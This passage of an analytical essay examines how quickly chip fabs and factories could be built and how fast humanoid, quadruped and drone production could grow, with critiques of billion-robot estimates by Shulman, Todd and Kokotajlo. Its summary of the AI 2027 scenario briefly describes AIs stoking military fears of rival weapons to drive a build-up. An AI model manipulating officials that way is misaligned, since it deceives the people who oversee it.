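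Officials also moved quickly. Tesla had its land three months after signing with Shanghai, and *China-made Tesla Model Y Project was officially launched in Shanghai*, from the city's industry commission (SHEITC), credits strong support from national ministries. xAI saved time by using an existing building and generating its own electricity from gas turbines. It put the turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi, and Epoch AI thinks this may have been to get faster approval. In May 2025, campaigners photographed 35 turbines running at Colossus 1, but the turbine permit that Epoch AI lists for the site dates from July.

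Tesla must also have ordered its machinery long before the Shanghai building was ready, because it was building trial cars within nine months. Ford's supplier did the same for the Michigan plant by setting up the equipment elsewhere first. This overlap can cut months from the critical part of the schedule, but only if the design is settled early enough to order the equipment.

It is less clear that nearby suppliers help a factory deliver its first product sooner. Tesla was still planning to switch to more Chinese parts when it delivered its first Shanghai-built cars, so local suppliers may have done more to lower its costs than to speed up the opening. Nearby suppliers probably help most with building and equipping the plant, since in Taiwan the same firms and crews build one fab after another.

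### Power and machines with long waiting times

Getting electricity to a site now often takes longer than constructing the building. The backlog for large gas turbines stretches into the early 2030s, according to Neon Vagabond's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. A typical solar, wind or battery project takes about five years, including permits and grid connection studies, and a transmission line takes about ten. AEP Ohio, a utility, had to pause new data centre connections. The building itself now does little to limit the pace. Meta, for example, put up some of its Ohio data centre as large tents.

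The turbine backlog doesn't delay every buyer equally. Within 16 months, xAI installed enough generating capacity at Colossus 2 for about 900 megawatts of computing, so a rich and determined buyer can evidently find turbines, perhaps smaller or used ones, or ones that another customer had reserved. But this leaves fewer turbines for other buyers, and a country that tried to power hundreds of such sites at once would not find enough of them.

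Grid connections need substations, and manufacturers mostly build the large transformers in them to order. At Colossus 1, the third substation looked finished in September 2025, but images didn't show it connected to the building until February 2026, 22 months after work on the site began. The computers ran on power from other sources for most of that time.

The chipmaking machines with the longest waits are lithography tools, which print circuits onto the wafer. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the kind that the most advanced chips require. TSMC told investors in July 2026 that it plans its purchases with toolmakers well in advance and foresees no bottleneck. A newcomer would still have to wait behind TSMC's orders or persuade a government to take machines from TSMC.

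### Delays that law and money can remove

A government that wanted to speed up construction could grant permits in weeks, allow night work, settle who pays for idle capacity and let in foreign technicians. Builders can pay for early orders, spare equipment and a place nearer the front of a queue. Comparing countries gives a rough idea of how much time all this could save. If Exyte is right, building in the United States adds about 19 months to a fab, and most of that delay should be avoidable in principle, since the machines inside are the same. Ford's battery plant could presumably have opened a year or more earlier if Ford had needed the cells.

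Experience is harder to buy. TSMC had plenty of money and the support of the American government, but in Arizona it was short of people who knew how to install the equipment. It could bring some from Taiwan, but an actor building 20 fabs at once would exhaust that supply, just as the wartime aircraft industry ran short of supervisors. Mass-producing robots would require dozens of large factories, which would face the same problem.

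Even without the removable delays, builders need time to make the machines, install them, and run them until the product is good enough. Taiwan has experienced builders, quick permits and a government that depends on the chip industry, yet a fab there still takes about 20 months to produce its first wafers. Shanghai did nearly everything it could for Tesla, and the first cars still took a year. These two times are better estimates of the unavoidable delay with present methods than any Western average, and growth models that include a construction delay should start from them.

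These build times leave few options for an actor whose AI lead lasts three to nine months. It could fill an existing building with computers if it already had the chips. If it had prepared everything in advance, it might get trial products from a new factory in China just before the lead ran out, but it could not get any chips from a new fab in that time.

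## Robot production today and the parts that limit it

Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and about 33 million wheeled ones, most of them vacuum cleaners. They asked how fast output could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They looked at how much past emergencies had sped up production and, separately, at the factories and parts that a large build-up would need.

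| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 4× |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3× |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 1.1× |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | 1.2× |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 1.3× |

Humanoid output is growing fastest, but this trend is the least reliable because volumes are still tiny and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière put more trust in the trend for quadrupeds, which customers buy for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese manufacturers sell the cheapest quadrupeds for about $1,600, over 90% less than the American firm Boston Dynamics charges. Robotic arms are an old product and their sales grow slowly, although sales picked up again in the 2010s as Chinese industry expanded.

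If all these trends continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids, 24 million quadrupeds, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots in 2031. These must be totals of robots ever made, not yearly output, because at the doubling times in the table, yearly output in 2031 would be only about 73 million drones and 108 million wheeled robots.

### Humanoid output in 2026

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids the world makes. Denain and Rivière's figure for 2025 matches the one in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026). Among other market research firms, Omdia counted just over 13,000 (Fortune, 2026), IDC about 18,000 (CGTN, 2026), and Interact Analysis more than 20,000.

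Estimates of humanoid robot shipments vary even more for the first half of 2026. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives 19,100 for the whole world, while Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) gives more than 40,000 for China alone. That number comes from a Chinese industry body, which has a reason to count generously. Another Chinese body counted 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Some of the disagreement is probably over what counts as a humanoid, since many of these robots are small and some have wheels instead of legs.

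The growth rates agree better than the totals. TechNode's figure is 3.7 times the one for the first half of 2025. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000 shipments and found that they had nearly quadrupled. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that IDC counted nearly 25,000, up 432%. These figures imply that shipments doubled every five to just over six months.

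Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026, as many as in all of 2025. That brought the total for the first nine months to over 38,000, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), which cites Counterpoint. The third-quarter rate is equivalent to 64,000 a year, so output has doubled about every seven months since mid-2025. Measured only from the first half of 2026, the doubling time is about eight months, but one quarter is too short a period to show that growth is slowing.

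Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, ship about three-quarters of the total. AgiBot had made just over 5,000 humanoids by the start of 2026. By September it had made 20,000, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

The largest American effort is Tesla's Optimus robot. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla was building several hundred a week. Even 300 a week would be about 16,000 a year. In October Tesla announced that production had begun at its factory in Fremont, California, in space where it used to build two of its car models, but it didn't disclose the output. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reported that Tesla designed the line for a million robots a year. Elon Musk said that reaching 20,000 a week, or about a million a year, would take at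 least another year, and that other companies wouldn't get their first robots until about the end of 2027.

Few humanoids do the work that would create an enormous market. According to Counterpoint, more than 60% went into entertainment, research and collecting training data in the first half of 2026. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, about 4,000 robots in total. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve the public in parks, shops and other venues. The current boom is therefore not the demand shock that Denain and Rivière had in mind, and it may be a poor guide to how fast production could grow if factories ordered millions of robots.

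### Growth after past demand shocks

Denain and Rivière estimated the effect of a sudden rise in demand by comparing the annual multipliers of six products before and after it. The last two columns of the table follow from their figures.

| Product | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Doubling time after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months | 2.2 |
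| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 5.6 months | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5.4 months | 4.65 |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months | 1.2 |
| American and European shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months | 1.7 |

They conclude that a shock raises the annual multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 "in the most comparable cases". Four of the six products fall within that range, while synthetic rubber is far above it and world drone output is below it.

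The rubber and drone cases are the two extremes of only six, so dropping them makes the range look much more certain than it is. There are still reasons to drop both. The rubber industry started from almost nothing, so its growth before the war is a poor baseline, and it took four years to build even with government funding. The drone figure is for world output, so it doesn't show how fast Ukraine's own output grew.

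Applying one industry's ratio to another is also questionable, because the ratio depends on how fast output was growing beforehand. American tanks and modern shells both have a ratio of 1.7, but tank output doubled almost three times as fast. Forecasters who apply the ratio to a product whose output is already growing quickly can get a growth rate that no industry in the table achieved.

Denain and Rivière assume that the current boom slows down and that the world makes about 200,000 humanoid robots a year by the end of 2027, with output doubling every nine months, or multiplying by 2.5 each year. A shock at that point would raise the annual multiplier to between 3.5 and 5.5, bringing output to roughly 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Reaching the upper figure would require faster growth than synthetic rubber production achieved from near zero.

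Using the growth rates themselves gives lower and more varied results. From the same 200,000 a year, humanoid output would reach about 1 million a year if it grew like shell production, 4.4 million if it grew like fighter production, and 18 million if it grew like American tank production. This method seems to use the evidence better, although demand for robots that could replace most manual workers might be stronger than demand for anything in the table. But a robot company can't order whole industries to switch products, as wartime governments could.

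For quadrupeds, the factor of 1.4 to 2.2 gives doubling times of five to eight months. For arms, wheeled robots and drones, Denain and Rivière give 10 to 16 months. The 16-month figure is a little optimistic for arms, which are growing so slowly now that a factor of 1.4 would give a doubling time of about 20 months.

### Floor space and workers

Past growth rates don't show what would limit a robot build-up, so Denain and Rivière also worked out what a build-up would require. They based their estimate of factory space on RoboFab, the American company Agility's humanoid plant. It has 70,000 square feet and makes 150 to 500 robots a year, but Agility's target is 10,000. Assuming the plant can reach 60% of that target, it would make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year, compared with about 0.1 cars per square foot at car factories.

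At that density, 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet, or some 37 plants the size of Ford's in Louisville. RoboFab's actual output per square foot is 12 to 40 times lower than assumed, so the estimate depends on output the plant has not yet achieved. The similarity to car factories still makes the estimate reasonable. A humanoid is smaller than a car, and low sales could easily explain RoboFab's low output.

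The estimate for workers is less certain. Denain and Rivière suggest 40,000 people to build the factories and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run them, based on battery and car plants. They mention that scaling up from RoboFab's planned staff of 500 would give a higher number. It would give nearly 800,000, because 110 million square feet is almost 1,600 times RoboFab's floor space. Larger plants would surely need fewer people per robot, but the true number could still be several times the upper estimate of 120,000.

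Even needing to hire 800,000 workers would probably not stop a determined government. The American aircraft industry, including its suppliers, added about two million people in four years, and most robot assembly jobs don't need advanced skills. Companies could train the workers while the factories were going up. Construction would cause the more serious delay, since a new plant takes most of a year even in China.

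### Why gearboxes set the ceiling

For each part, Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output by the number one robot needs. The result is the most robots that existing supply could support each year if all of it went to robots.

| Part | Humanoids a year | Quadrupeds a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | – |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
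| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | – |
| Lead screws or ball screws | 2,500,000 | – |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 7,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 10,000,000 |

Most other parts are made in such large numbers that demand from robots would hardly affect the market. For example, the world makes 31 billion miniature motion and pressure sensors and tens of billions of bearings a year.

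Precision reducers are the scarcest parts. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so a robot needs one of these gearboxes at each major joint to convert speed into turning force. Planetary reducers, in which small gears circle a central one, carry heavy loads at joints such as the hips. Cycloidal reducers are common in elbows. Strain wave reducers, which use a thin, flexible gear, are compact enough for wrists and fingers.

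The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list uses six precision planetary reducers and four cycloidal reducers. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, and each supply is enough for about 500,000 humanoids. The world also makes about 12 million strain wave reducers a year, enough for at most a million robots, which implies that each humanoid uses 12 of them and 22 reducers in total.

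In 2025 this ceiling was about 30 times actual output. In the third quarter of 2026 it was eight times the rate of output, or three doublings away. If output kept doubling every seven months and the supply of reducers stayed the same, humanoid makers would need the entire supply by spring 2028.

The real ceiling could be lower, because manufacturers of industrial arms need the same kinds of gearboxes and would still be buying them. It could also be higher, because public data on these parts is poor and market figures may miss the gearboxes Unitree designs itself.

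### How fast reducer output could grow

Reducers are much easier to make than chips because they need tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres, and no clean rooms. Japanese companies used to dominate the market, but Chinese competitors, often based in the same industrial districts as the robot makers they supply, are investing heavily and accepting lower profits. Eleven forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expect Chinese companies to supply about two-thirds of the world's precision reducers by the end of 2030. An American robot maker cut off from China would therefore face a much lower production limit than the global one.

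Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without any shock, based on current expansion plans. This would be enough for about 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. After a shock, they think output could rise to 10 to 30 times its present level, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

The demand-shock table offers a rough check on the 10- to 30-fold increase, which was not derived from a plant-by-plant estimate. If reducer output has already doubled when the shock arrives, it must then grow 5- to 15-fold in three years, or 1.7- to 2.5-fold a year. Shell production reached the lower annual rate, and fighter production exceeded the upper one. If the first year brings almost no extra output because the new plants are still under construction, output must grow 2.2- to 3.9-fold in each of the other two years. The lower half of the range therefore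 looks quite realistic, while the upper half requires growth close to the best wartime performance.

### What dexterous hands would add

The humanoid in the parts list is fairly cheap and doesn't have very dexterous hands. Tesla has chosen a more complicated design, with about 50 actuators (motorised joints) per hand by Denain and Rivière's count. They estimate that if much of the industry followed, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. If it tripled, a supply of reducers for 5 to 15 million humanoids would be enough for only about 1.7 to 5 million.

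That calculation treats all reducers as interchangeable, but finger joints need much smaller gearboxes than hips or shoulders, and existing strain wave factories may not be able to make them in quantity. Dexterous hands could therefore limit production even if ordinary reducers were plentiful.

Tesla's experience suggests that parts can limit robot production. Lambert reported that the hands on its Optimus robots were breaking and that suppliers couldn't keep up. According to 易, Tesla has largely settled the design of the rest of the robot, but the hand is still the hardest piece of hardware, partly because of its custom gears. Musk expects the scale-up to be slow because the robot has about 10,000 parts and output depends on whichever part is in shortest supply.

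Denain and Rivière are less worried, because the first big customers would probably be warehouses and light industry, where simple grippers are often enough. They also point out that better software can make up for simple hardware. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has done high-precision tasks with basic grippers.

However, their scenario begins with robots that can do most of the manual tasks that people can. If such robots need good hands, the shock will come with a large increase in the number of gearboxes per robot. If clever software makes grippers sufficient, the original parts list still applies. The difference could change the forecast by a factor of three, and an AI-enabled actor would have good reason to work on the software.

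### Forecasts for the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière's final forecasts assume that the shock comes at the end of 2027. Building new factories and reducer plants would take much of 2028, leaving about two years of rapid growth. If humanoid output follows its assumed trend in 2028, it will be about 500,000 a year when the new capacity opens. The last column shows how fast output would then have to grow.

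| Humanoids a year at the end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's judgement | Annual multiplier needed in 2029 and 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | clearly achievable | 1.7–2.4 |
| 5–10 million | plausible | 3.2–4.5 |
| over 15 million | only if much goes unusually well | over 5.5 |

The lowest forecast is very cautious. If output kept doubling every nine months after 2027, with no shock, it would pass 3 million a year by the end of 2030. The forecast is lower because the supply of reducers may not keep up with that trend under current expansion plans.

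The middle forecast requires production to grow at a rate between those of American fighters and tanks, so it is plausible but far from certain. It also depends on reducer makers expanding at least tenfold and on robots having simple hands. The highest forecast would need faster growth than any of the six cases.

They forecast that making 2 to 5 million quadrupeds a year is clearly achievable, with a central estimate of 8 to 15 million. But each quadruped uses four planetary reducers, which humanoids also need. Making 10 million humanoids and 15 million quadrupeds in the same year would take 120 million reducers, which is 40 times the present supply and more than the most optimistic reducer forecast allows. The world could probably reach the top of either the humanoid or the quadruped range, but not both in the same year.

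Drone production could grow sooner because, as Ukraine's workshops showed, assembling drones doesn't require large new factories. Denain and Rivière consider 100 to 200 million drones a year achievable by the end of 2030, and 300 to 500 million ambitious but physically plausible. A billion would need a very large expansion in propeller production, and they think it unlikely in three years.

Ordinary market forecasts are far lower. IDC (2026) expects shipments of just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030, which would mean growth slows to a doubling about every 15 months. Demand will depend on how useful the robots become, and perhaps on governments. On Metaculus, 31 forecasters give an 80% chance that, before 2031, some organisation or state will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing.

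For an actor with a short AI lead, output in the first few months matters more than the forecast for 2030. Suppose the lead begins at the end of 2027 and lasts nine months, the longest recent estimate for the United States and China. At the assumed trend, the world would build only a little over 200,000 humanoids in that time, and new factories would add few if any. If present market shares last, more than nine in ten would probably be Chinese.

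### AI managers and robot workers

All these forecasts assume ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the build-up. Denain and Rivière deliberately leave out what might change if a superintelligent AI were in charge. They also leave out robots that help build more robots, although they expect such robots to shorten the timeline after the first few waves of production.

Replacing assembly workers with robots would not raise output much by itself, because labour isn't the tightest constraint in their estimate. If humanoids worked as well as people, an industry making a million of them a year could use its own output to staff all the factories needed to make 10 million a year, even if those factories had 800,000 jobs to fill, but it would still be short of gearboxes. To raise the limit on output, robots or AI managers would have to speed up the construction of reducer plants, get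 more out of the existing ones, or redesign the robots to need fewer precision gears.

The component ceilings also don't include the machine tools that cut and grind the gears. Machine tools were among the scarcest inputs for American aircraft production until the end of 1942. A 10- to 30-fold increase in reducer output would require a great many of these tools, and their manufacturers would have to expand first.

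## The claim that car factories could turn out a billion robots a year

Some writers argue that converted car factories could make about a billion humanoids a year, perhaps within five years, or within one year if a superintelligent AI ran the conversion. Denain and Rivière think the world could make more than 15 million a year by the end of 2030 only if much went unusually well. Bank of America expects about 3 billion humanoids to exist by 2060, according to Fortune (2026), which is as many as factories making a billion a year would build in three years.

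The claim is based on weight, since the machinery that the car industry produces each year weighs more than a billion robots would. The main question is whether weight is a good measure of what the industry could make instead.

### Shulman's argument

An influential version of the argument comes from Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a 2023 podcast interview. Patel asked Shulman, an adviser to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, how a very capable AI running on servers would change the physical world. Shulman compared robot makers, which produced a few hundred thousand industrial robots a year and earned tens of billions of dollars, with carmakers, which produced more than 60 million cars and earned over $2 trillion. He said that if the car industry switched to robots and produced the same mass of machines, it could make a billion human-sized robots a year. He added that American industry had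 converted to war production within several years without superhuman managers.

Shulman thought hands would be the scarcest part of the robot. Manufacturers made few of them, partly because nobody had software that could control them well, so he expected good software to lead to mass production. Until then, human workers could do the manual work under an AI's direction.

Shulman expected the stock of robots to double in less than a year at first, and later in months. Such growth is expensive because a company that now spreads the cost of a factory over ten years would have to recover most of it in one, which raises the capital cost of each robot up to tenfold. He expected mass production, better designs and no longer paying skilled workers to cut costs by about as much. If he is right, investors could afford very fast growth, but the calculation doesn't show how quickly anyone could build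 and equip the factories.

In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman defended the claim that construction could speed up a hundredfold or more. He said that the number of robot builders would grow with the amount of building, and that China and Dubai have put up whole cities very quickly where the law allowed it and returns were high. This is a good answer to worries about permits, but it doesn't address a shortage of parts.

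### Todd's arithmetic

In 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, put explicit numbers on the claim. He took world production as 90 million cars a year and the weight of a car as 1,500 kg:

90 million × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg a year

He then assumed that half of this capacity would carry over to robots weighing 80 kg each:

135 billion kg × 0.5 ÷ 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year

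Todd rounded the result to a billion and guessed that the switch from cars to robots could take less than five years, citing the wartime conversion of car companies. Shulman's figure of 60 million cars would give only about 560 million robots under the same assumptions, so Shulman's estimate of a billion requires nearly all the car-making capacity to transfer to robot production.

Todd also explained why anyone would want so many robots. He put the price of a humanoid at about $100,000 and assumed that costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production, so a thousandfold increase in production would bring the price down to about $10,000. Because a humanoid contains perhaps a tenth of the material in a car, he thought it might eventually cost $1,000, and he doubled that to $2,000 to allow for the parts that control fine movement. A $10,000 robot that worked day and night for three years would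 cost about $0.40 an hour in hardware. Including maintenance, electricity and computing, Todd expected a total below $1 an hour in the long run.

One reader objected that machines running almost nonstop would need far more repairs than Todd assumed. A car used that heavily would cover about a million miles in three years, and the reader suggested that maintenance might cost 220% of the purchase price. Even then, a $10,000 robot would cost only about $1.20 an hour in hardware and repairs, so the demand argument still holds if robots can replace human workers. Todd accepted that demand would be lower if the robots were clumsy or if a public backlash led governments to ban them from many jobs.

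His slower estimate assumes that car factories can't or won't convert. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes about 17 doublings, or 17 years if output doubles every year, as Tesla's car production did in many years. At 30% growth a year, which many large companies have sustained, it would take 44 years.

Humanoid makers have since moved ahead of this slower path. In the third quarter of 2026 they were building robots at a rate of 64,000 a year, which would have to double about 14 times to reach a billion a year. That would take about eight years if output kept doubling every seven months and gearboxes didn't run out first.

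Finally, Todd guessed that superintelligence could make a scale-up 2 to 10 times faster than history suggests. That would shorten his five-year estimate to between six months and two and a half years, and the 17-year estimate to between 20 months and eight and a half years. Six months looks implausible, since even Tesla's Shanghai plant took longer than that to make its first trial cars.

### Kokotajlo's reply

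Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded to Todd with a faster estimate. He thought that production of combat aircraft in the Second World War had risen tenfold in the first one or two years and then roughly doubled each year. From this he estimated that robot output under human management would rise tenfold each year, going from 10,000 to a billion in five years. He guessed that output would reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence arriving, if it directed everything and governments waived the rules. He found a faster build-up easier to imagine than a slower one.

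The wartime figures don't support the five-year estimate. American military aircraft production rose ninefold from 1939 to 1941, which fits the slow end of Kokotajlo's description, but it never rose tenfold in one year. It rose 45-fold in the five years from 1939 to 1944, while his estimate requires a 100,000-fold rise in five years. Even if robot production started at 10,000 a year, grew tenfold annually for two years and then doubled annually for three, it would reach only 8 million a year.

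Todd noticed part of the problem. He replied that tenfold growth for five years sounded like a lot and that wartime industry hadn't quite managed it, which understates how far short it fell. He still agreed that superintelligence might plausibly make the build-up another five times faster.

A billion robots a year might still be possible if large car plants could switch to making robots all at once, as Shulman and Todd suggest. The tiny output of today's robot companies would then matter much less, because production would not have to double many times from a small base. The estimate therefore depends on how much of the car industry's capacity could be converted to making robots.

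### The robot economy in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot build-up in a detailed scenario about superintelligence. In the version where the United States and China keep racing, an American company develops superintelligence in December 2027, and the build-up follows in 2028. The American AI tells military leaders that China is preparing terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing.

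Both governments set up special economic zones, where they waive regulations and let AI act as the central planner. Investors contribute trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs move there for very high pay. They convert existing factories to make robots, which help build better factories. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones are making a million robots a month.

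That is 12 million a year, or about 1% of a billion, one year after superintelligence arrives. In his reply to Todd, Kokotajlo estimated that production would reach a billion a year in about the same time. His two estimates differ by a factor of more than 80, so both are better treated as informed guesses than as forecasts.

If the robots are humanoids, even the lower figure would require output to grow 60-fold in one year from the 200,000 a year that Denain and Rivière assume for the end of 2027. American synthetic rubber, the fastest-growing industry in their set of past emergencies, grew less than fivefold. The scenario's figure is easier to believe if it includes simpler machines. Kokotajlo has since said he has a mixture in mind, including factory robots, driverless vehicles and machines for mining and construction.

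*AI 2027* supports its growth rates with several comparisons. One is the wartime conversion of car factories, sped up by better management. Another is that a modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, so a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself within a year. The scenario's zones would double in about a year if they had to supply themselves, and they grow faster because they can buy from the ordinary economy. The weight comparison leaves out that a car plant doesn't make the presses, machine tools and buildings it would need to copy itself, which are harder to produce than an equal weight of cars.

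The scenario also notes that some plants and insects double in weeks. This is evidence that physics allows very fast reproduction, but it is little help in estimating how long the first converted factories would take.

Whether an AI lead lasts long enough to exploit depends more on the order of events in the scenario than on the number of robots. In late 2027 the Chinese project is only two or three months behind. Large-scale robot production comes about a year later, after the American lead has ended, and by 2029 both countries have large stocks of new weapons.

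### Where the fivefold speed-up came from

Kokotajlo explained the numbers in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He and his colleagues had looked at how fast economies changed when there was enough political will, as in the Second World War, and guessed that superintelligence could make such changes about five times faster.

They began by noting that the best managers seem to be much better than good ones, which suggests that human ability is not close to any natural limit. Kokotajlo argued that if Elon Musk can build up an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. That would make it at least four times as fast as those other industrialists, which he rounded up to "maybe five times faster overall".

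The first factor of two has some support, because Musk's Colossus 2 data centre started up in about half the usual time. But Musk could buy finished chips for it, while Tesla's robots depend on new parts. The second factor of two has no comparable evidence, because nobody has seen a superintelligence manage a factory.

The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked whether lobbying, regulation and people's slowness to adopt new technology would get in the way. Kokotajlo answered "Enormously" and said this is why the build-up takes a whole year in the scenario. He also argued that past production drives had faced bottlenecks, so their growth rates already reflect such delays. In his view, a critic would need to name a specific bottleneck that even superintelligence couldn't overcome quickly. People had suggested minerals such as lithium, but none of those he looked into came close to changing his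 conclusion.

Wartime growth rates already reflect the bottlenecks of the time, so he is right that a forecaster shouldn't subtract them again. But the rates include only the shortages that appeared as output grew by a factor of tens, so they are a poor guide to the shortages that would appear if an industry grew by a factor of thousands.

### The slower growth in *AI 2040*

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in 2026, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Robots still spread quickly, because companies have AI as good as the best human experts for much of the 2030s.

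In July 2026, Kokotajlo said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that, even without superintelligence, the number of AI workers could double about once or twice a year, because industry could produce more chips and robots at roughly that rate. In the plan's scenario, governments find this destabilising and limit growth to about one doubling a year by capping the total amount of computing power and robots and letting companies trade permits. In the scenario's economic model, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling every 16 months on average.

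If robot production doubled once or twice a year from its present rate, it would take 7 to 14 years to reach a billion a year. These growth rates are for AI at the level of human experts, so Kokotajlo hasn't withdrawn his faster estimates. But the rates are much lower than the tenfold annual growth he once thought humans could achieve without advanced AI, and they fit the production record far better.

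### Why weight is a poor measure

Todd's calculation implies that a factory could make more than nine robots in place of each car. Other ways of measuring the car industry give different answers:

| Measure | Robots a year if the whole industry converted |
|---|---|
| Weight, with half the capacity usable | 840 million |
| Revenue of $2 trillion, at $2,000 a robot | 1 billion |
| Revenue of $2 trillion, at $10,000 a robot | 200 million |
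| Factory floor space | about 80 million |

Revenue is a somewhat better measure than weight because it reflects the work that goes into the parts as well as the material. The revenue estimate reaches a billion robots a year only at Todd's lowest likely price, which he expects after much production experience, not at the start of a conversion. The floor-space estimate uses Denain and Rivière's uncertain assumption that a plant can make about nine humanoids in the space needed for ten cars.

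These measures don't show whether the car industry could make the joints. A billion humanoids a year would need about 2,000 times the present supply of precision gearboxes. For each car it gave up, the industry would have to make about 200 gearboxes. Car suppliers already make gears in large numbers, and some of their machines might be useful, but a machine that cuts gears for a car's gearbox may not be accurate enough for a robot's wrist.

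The shortage of artillery shells shows that weight can be a misleading measure of production capacity. The US Army wants 100,000 shells a month. At about 45 kg each, a year's supply would weigh as much as 36,000 cars, a tiny share of the car industry's output. But spare capacity in car plants did not make up for the specific machines that the Army's suppliers lacked.

### A manufacturing reader's objections

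A commenter on Todd's post, who apparently had experience in manufacturing, thought that the final factory is very rarely the bottleneck. Large plants depend on several layers of suppliers, often spread across a region, as around Volkswagen's plant in Wolfsburg. If one supplier fails to deliver, the assembly line stops. The suppliers would therefore have to convert too, and many of them would need to make quite different products.

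The reader also argued that cars are a poor comparison because they tolerate much larger errors. A full humanoid might have 240 degrees of freedom, or independent ways its parts can move. The reader thought closer comparisons were surgical robots and chipmaking chambers, which cost about $3 million each. Every finished robot would also need to be run in and calibrated so that all its joints worked together accurately. The reader expected the path from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years.

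The objection about suppliers has held up best, as Tesla's trouble getting enough robot hands suggests. The comparison with surgical robots is less convincing, because 240 degrees of freedom is far more than most useful robots need. Manufacturers also ship tens of thousands of humanoids a year, so the industry has moved beyond laboratory prototypes much sooner than the reader expected. Each robot probably takes time to calibrate, but a factory can calibrate many at once, and software can correct for small differences between them.

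Todd answered similar criticisms in an online discussion of his post. When someone objected that people would still want cars, he replied that converting half of the factories would still give about half a billion robots. He accepted that robots need more processing than cars and that he should have included a factor of two to account for it. But he also noted that many robots would weigh less than he had assumed, and that lighter parts are apparently easier to make. He was estimating only to the nearest factor of ten, so he didn't think these corrections changed his basic conclusion.

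That protects reasonably well against errors in the arithmetic. Using half the factories and allowing a factor of two for extra processing would still leave 210 million robots a year. It protects poorly against missing parts, because a factory that lacks only gearboxes still can't make robots. Todd acknowledged this gap and said he was especially keen to look into bottlenecks. He mentioned a suggestion that a billion robots a year would require ten times the world's lithium production, and asked people who knew more about manufacturing to comment.

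### What greater intelligence could shorten

An advanced AI could plausibly save a lot of time on design. It could redesign a robot to use fewer precision gears, adapt the design to machines a car plant already has, and prepare consistent drawings, which Ford lacked at Willow Run. It could also plan deliveries, find the causes of faulty parts and write the software that calibrates each robot. These are mostly information problems, and an AI with enough data could work on all of them at once.

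It would have less effect on the time needed to make and install machine tools, build gearbox plants and test parts for wear. To find out whether a gearbox lasts 2,000 hours, engineers can simulate it or test it under heavier loads, but eventually they have to run real gearboxes for a long time. A better design might avoid some of these steps, but it would need its own tests.

The wartime aircraft plants give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose physical work set the pace for the 18 months before a new plant's first aircraft, and poor organisation set it for the 13 months from then to full operation. An AI that made only the second part five times faster would cut the total from 31 months to about 21, a speed-up of 1.5 times. To make the whole process five times faster, it would also have to get the first aircraft out in under four months. Kokotajlo's multiplier therefore requires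 intelligence to speed up construction and tooling about as much as management.

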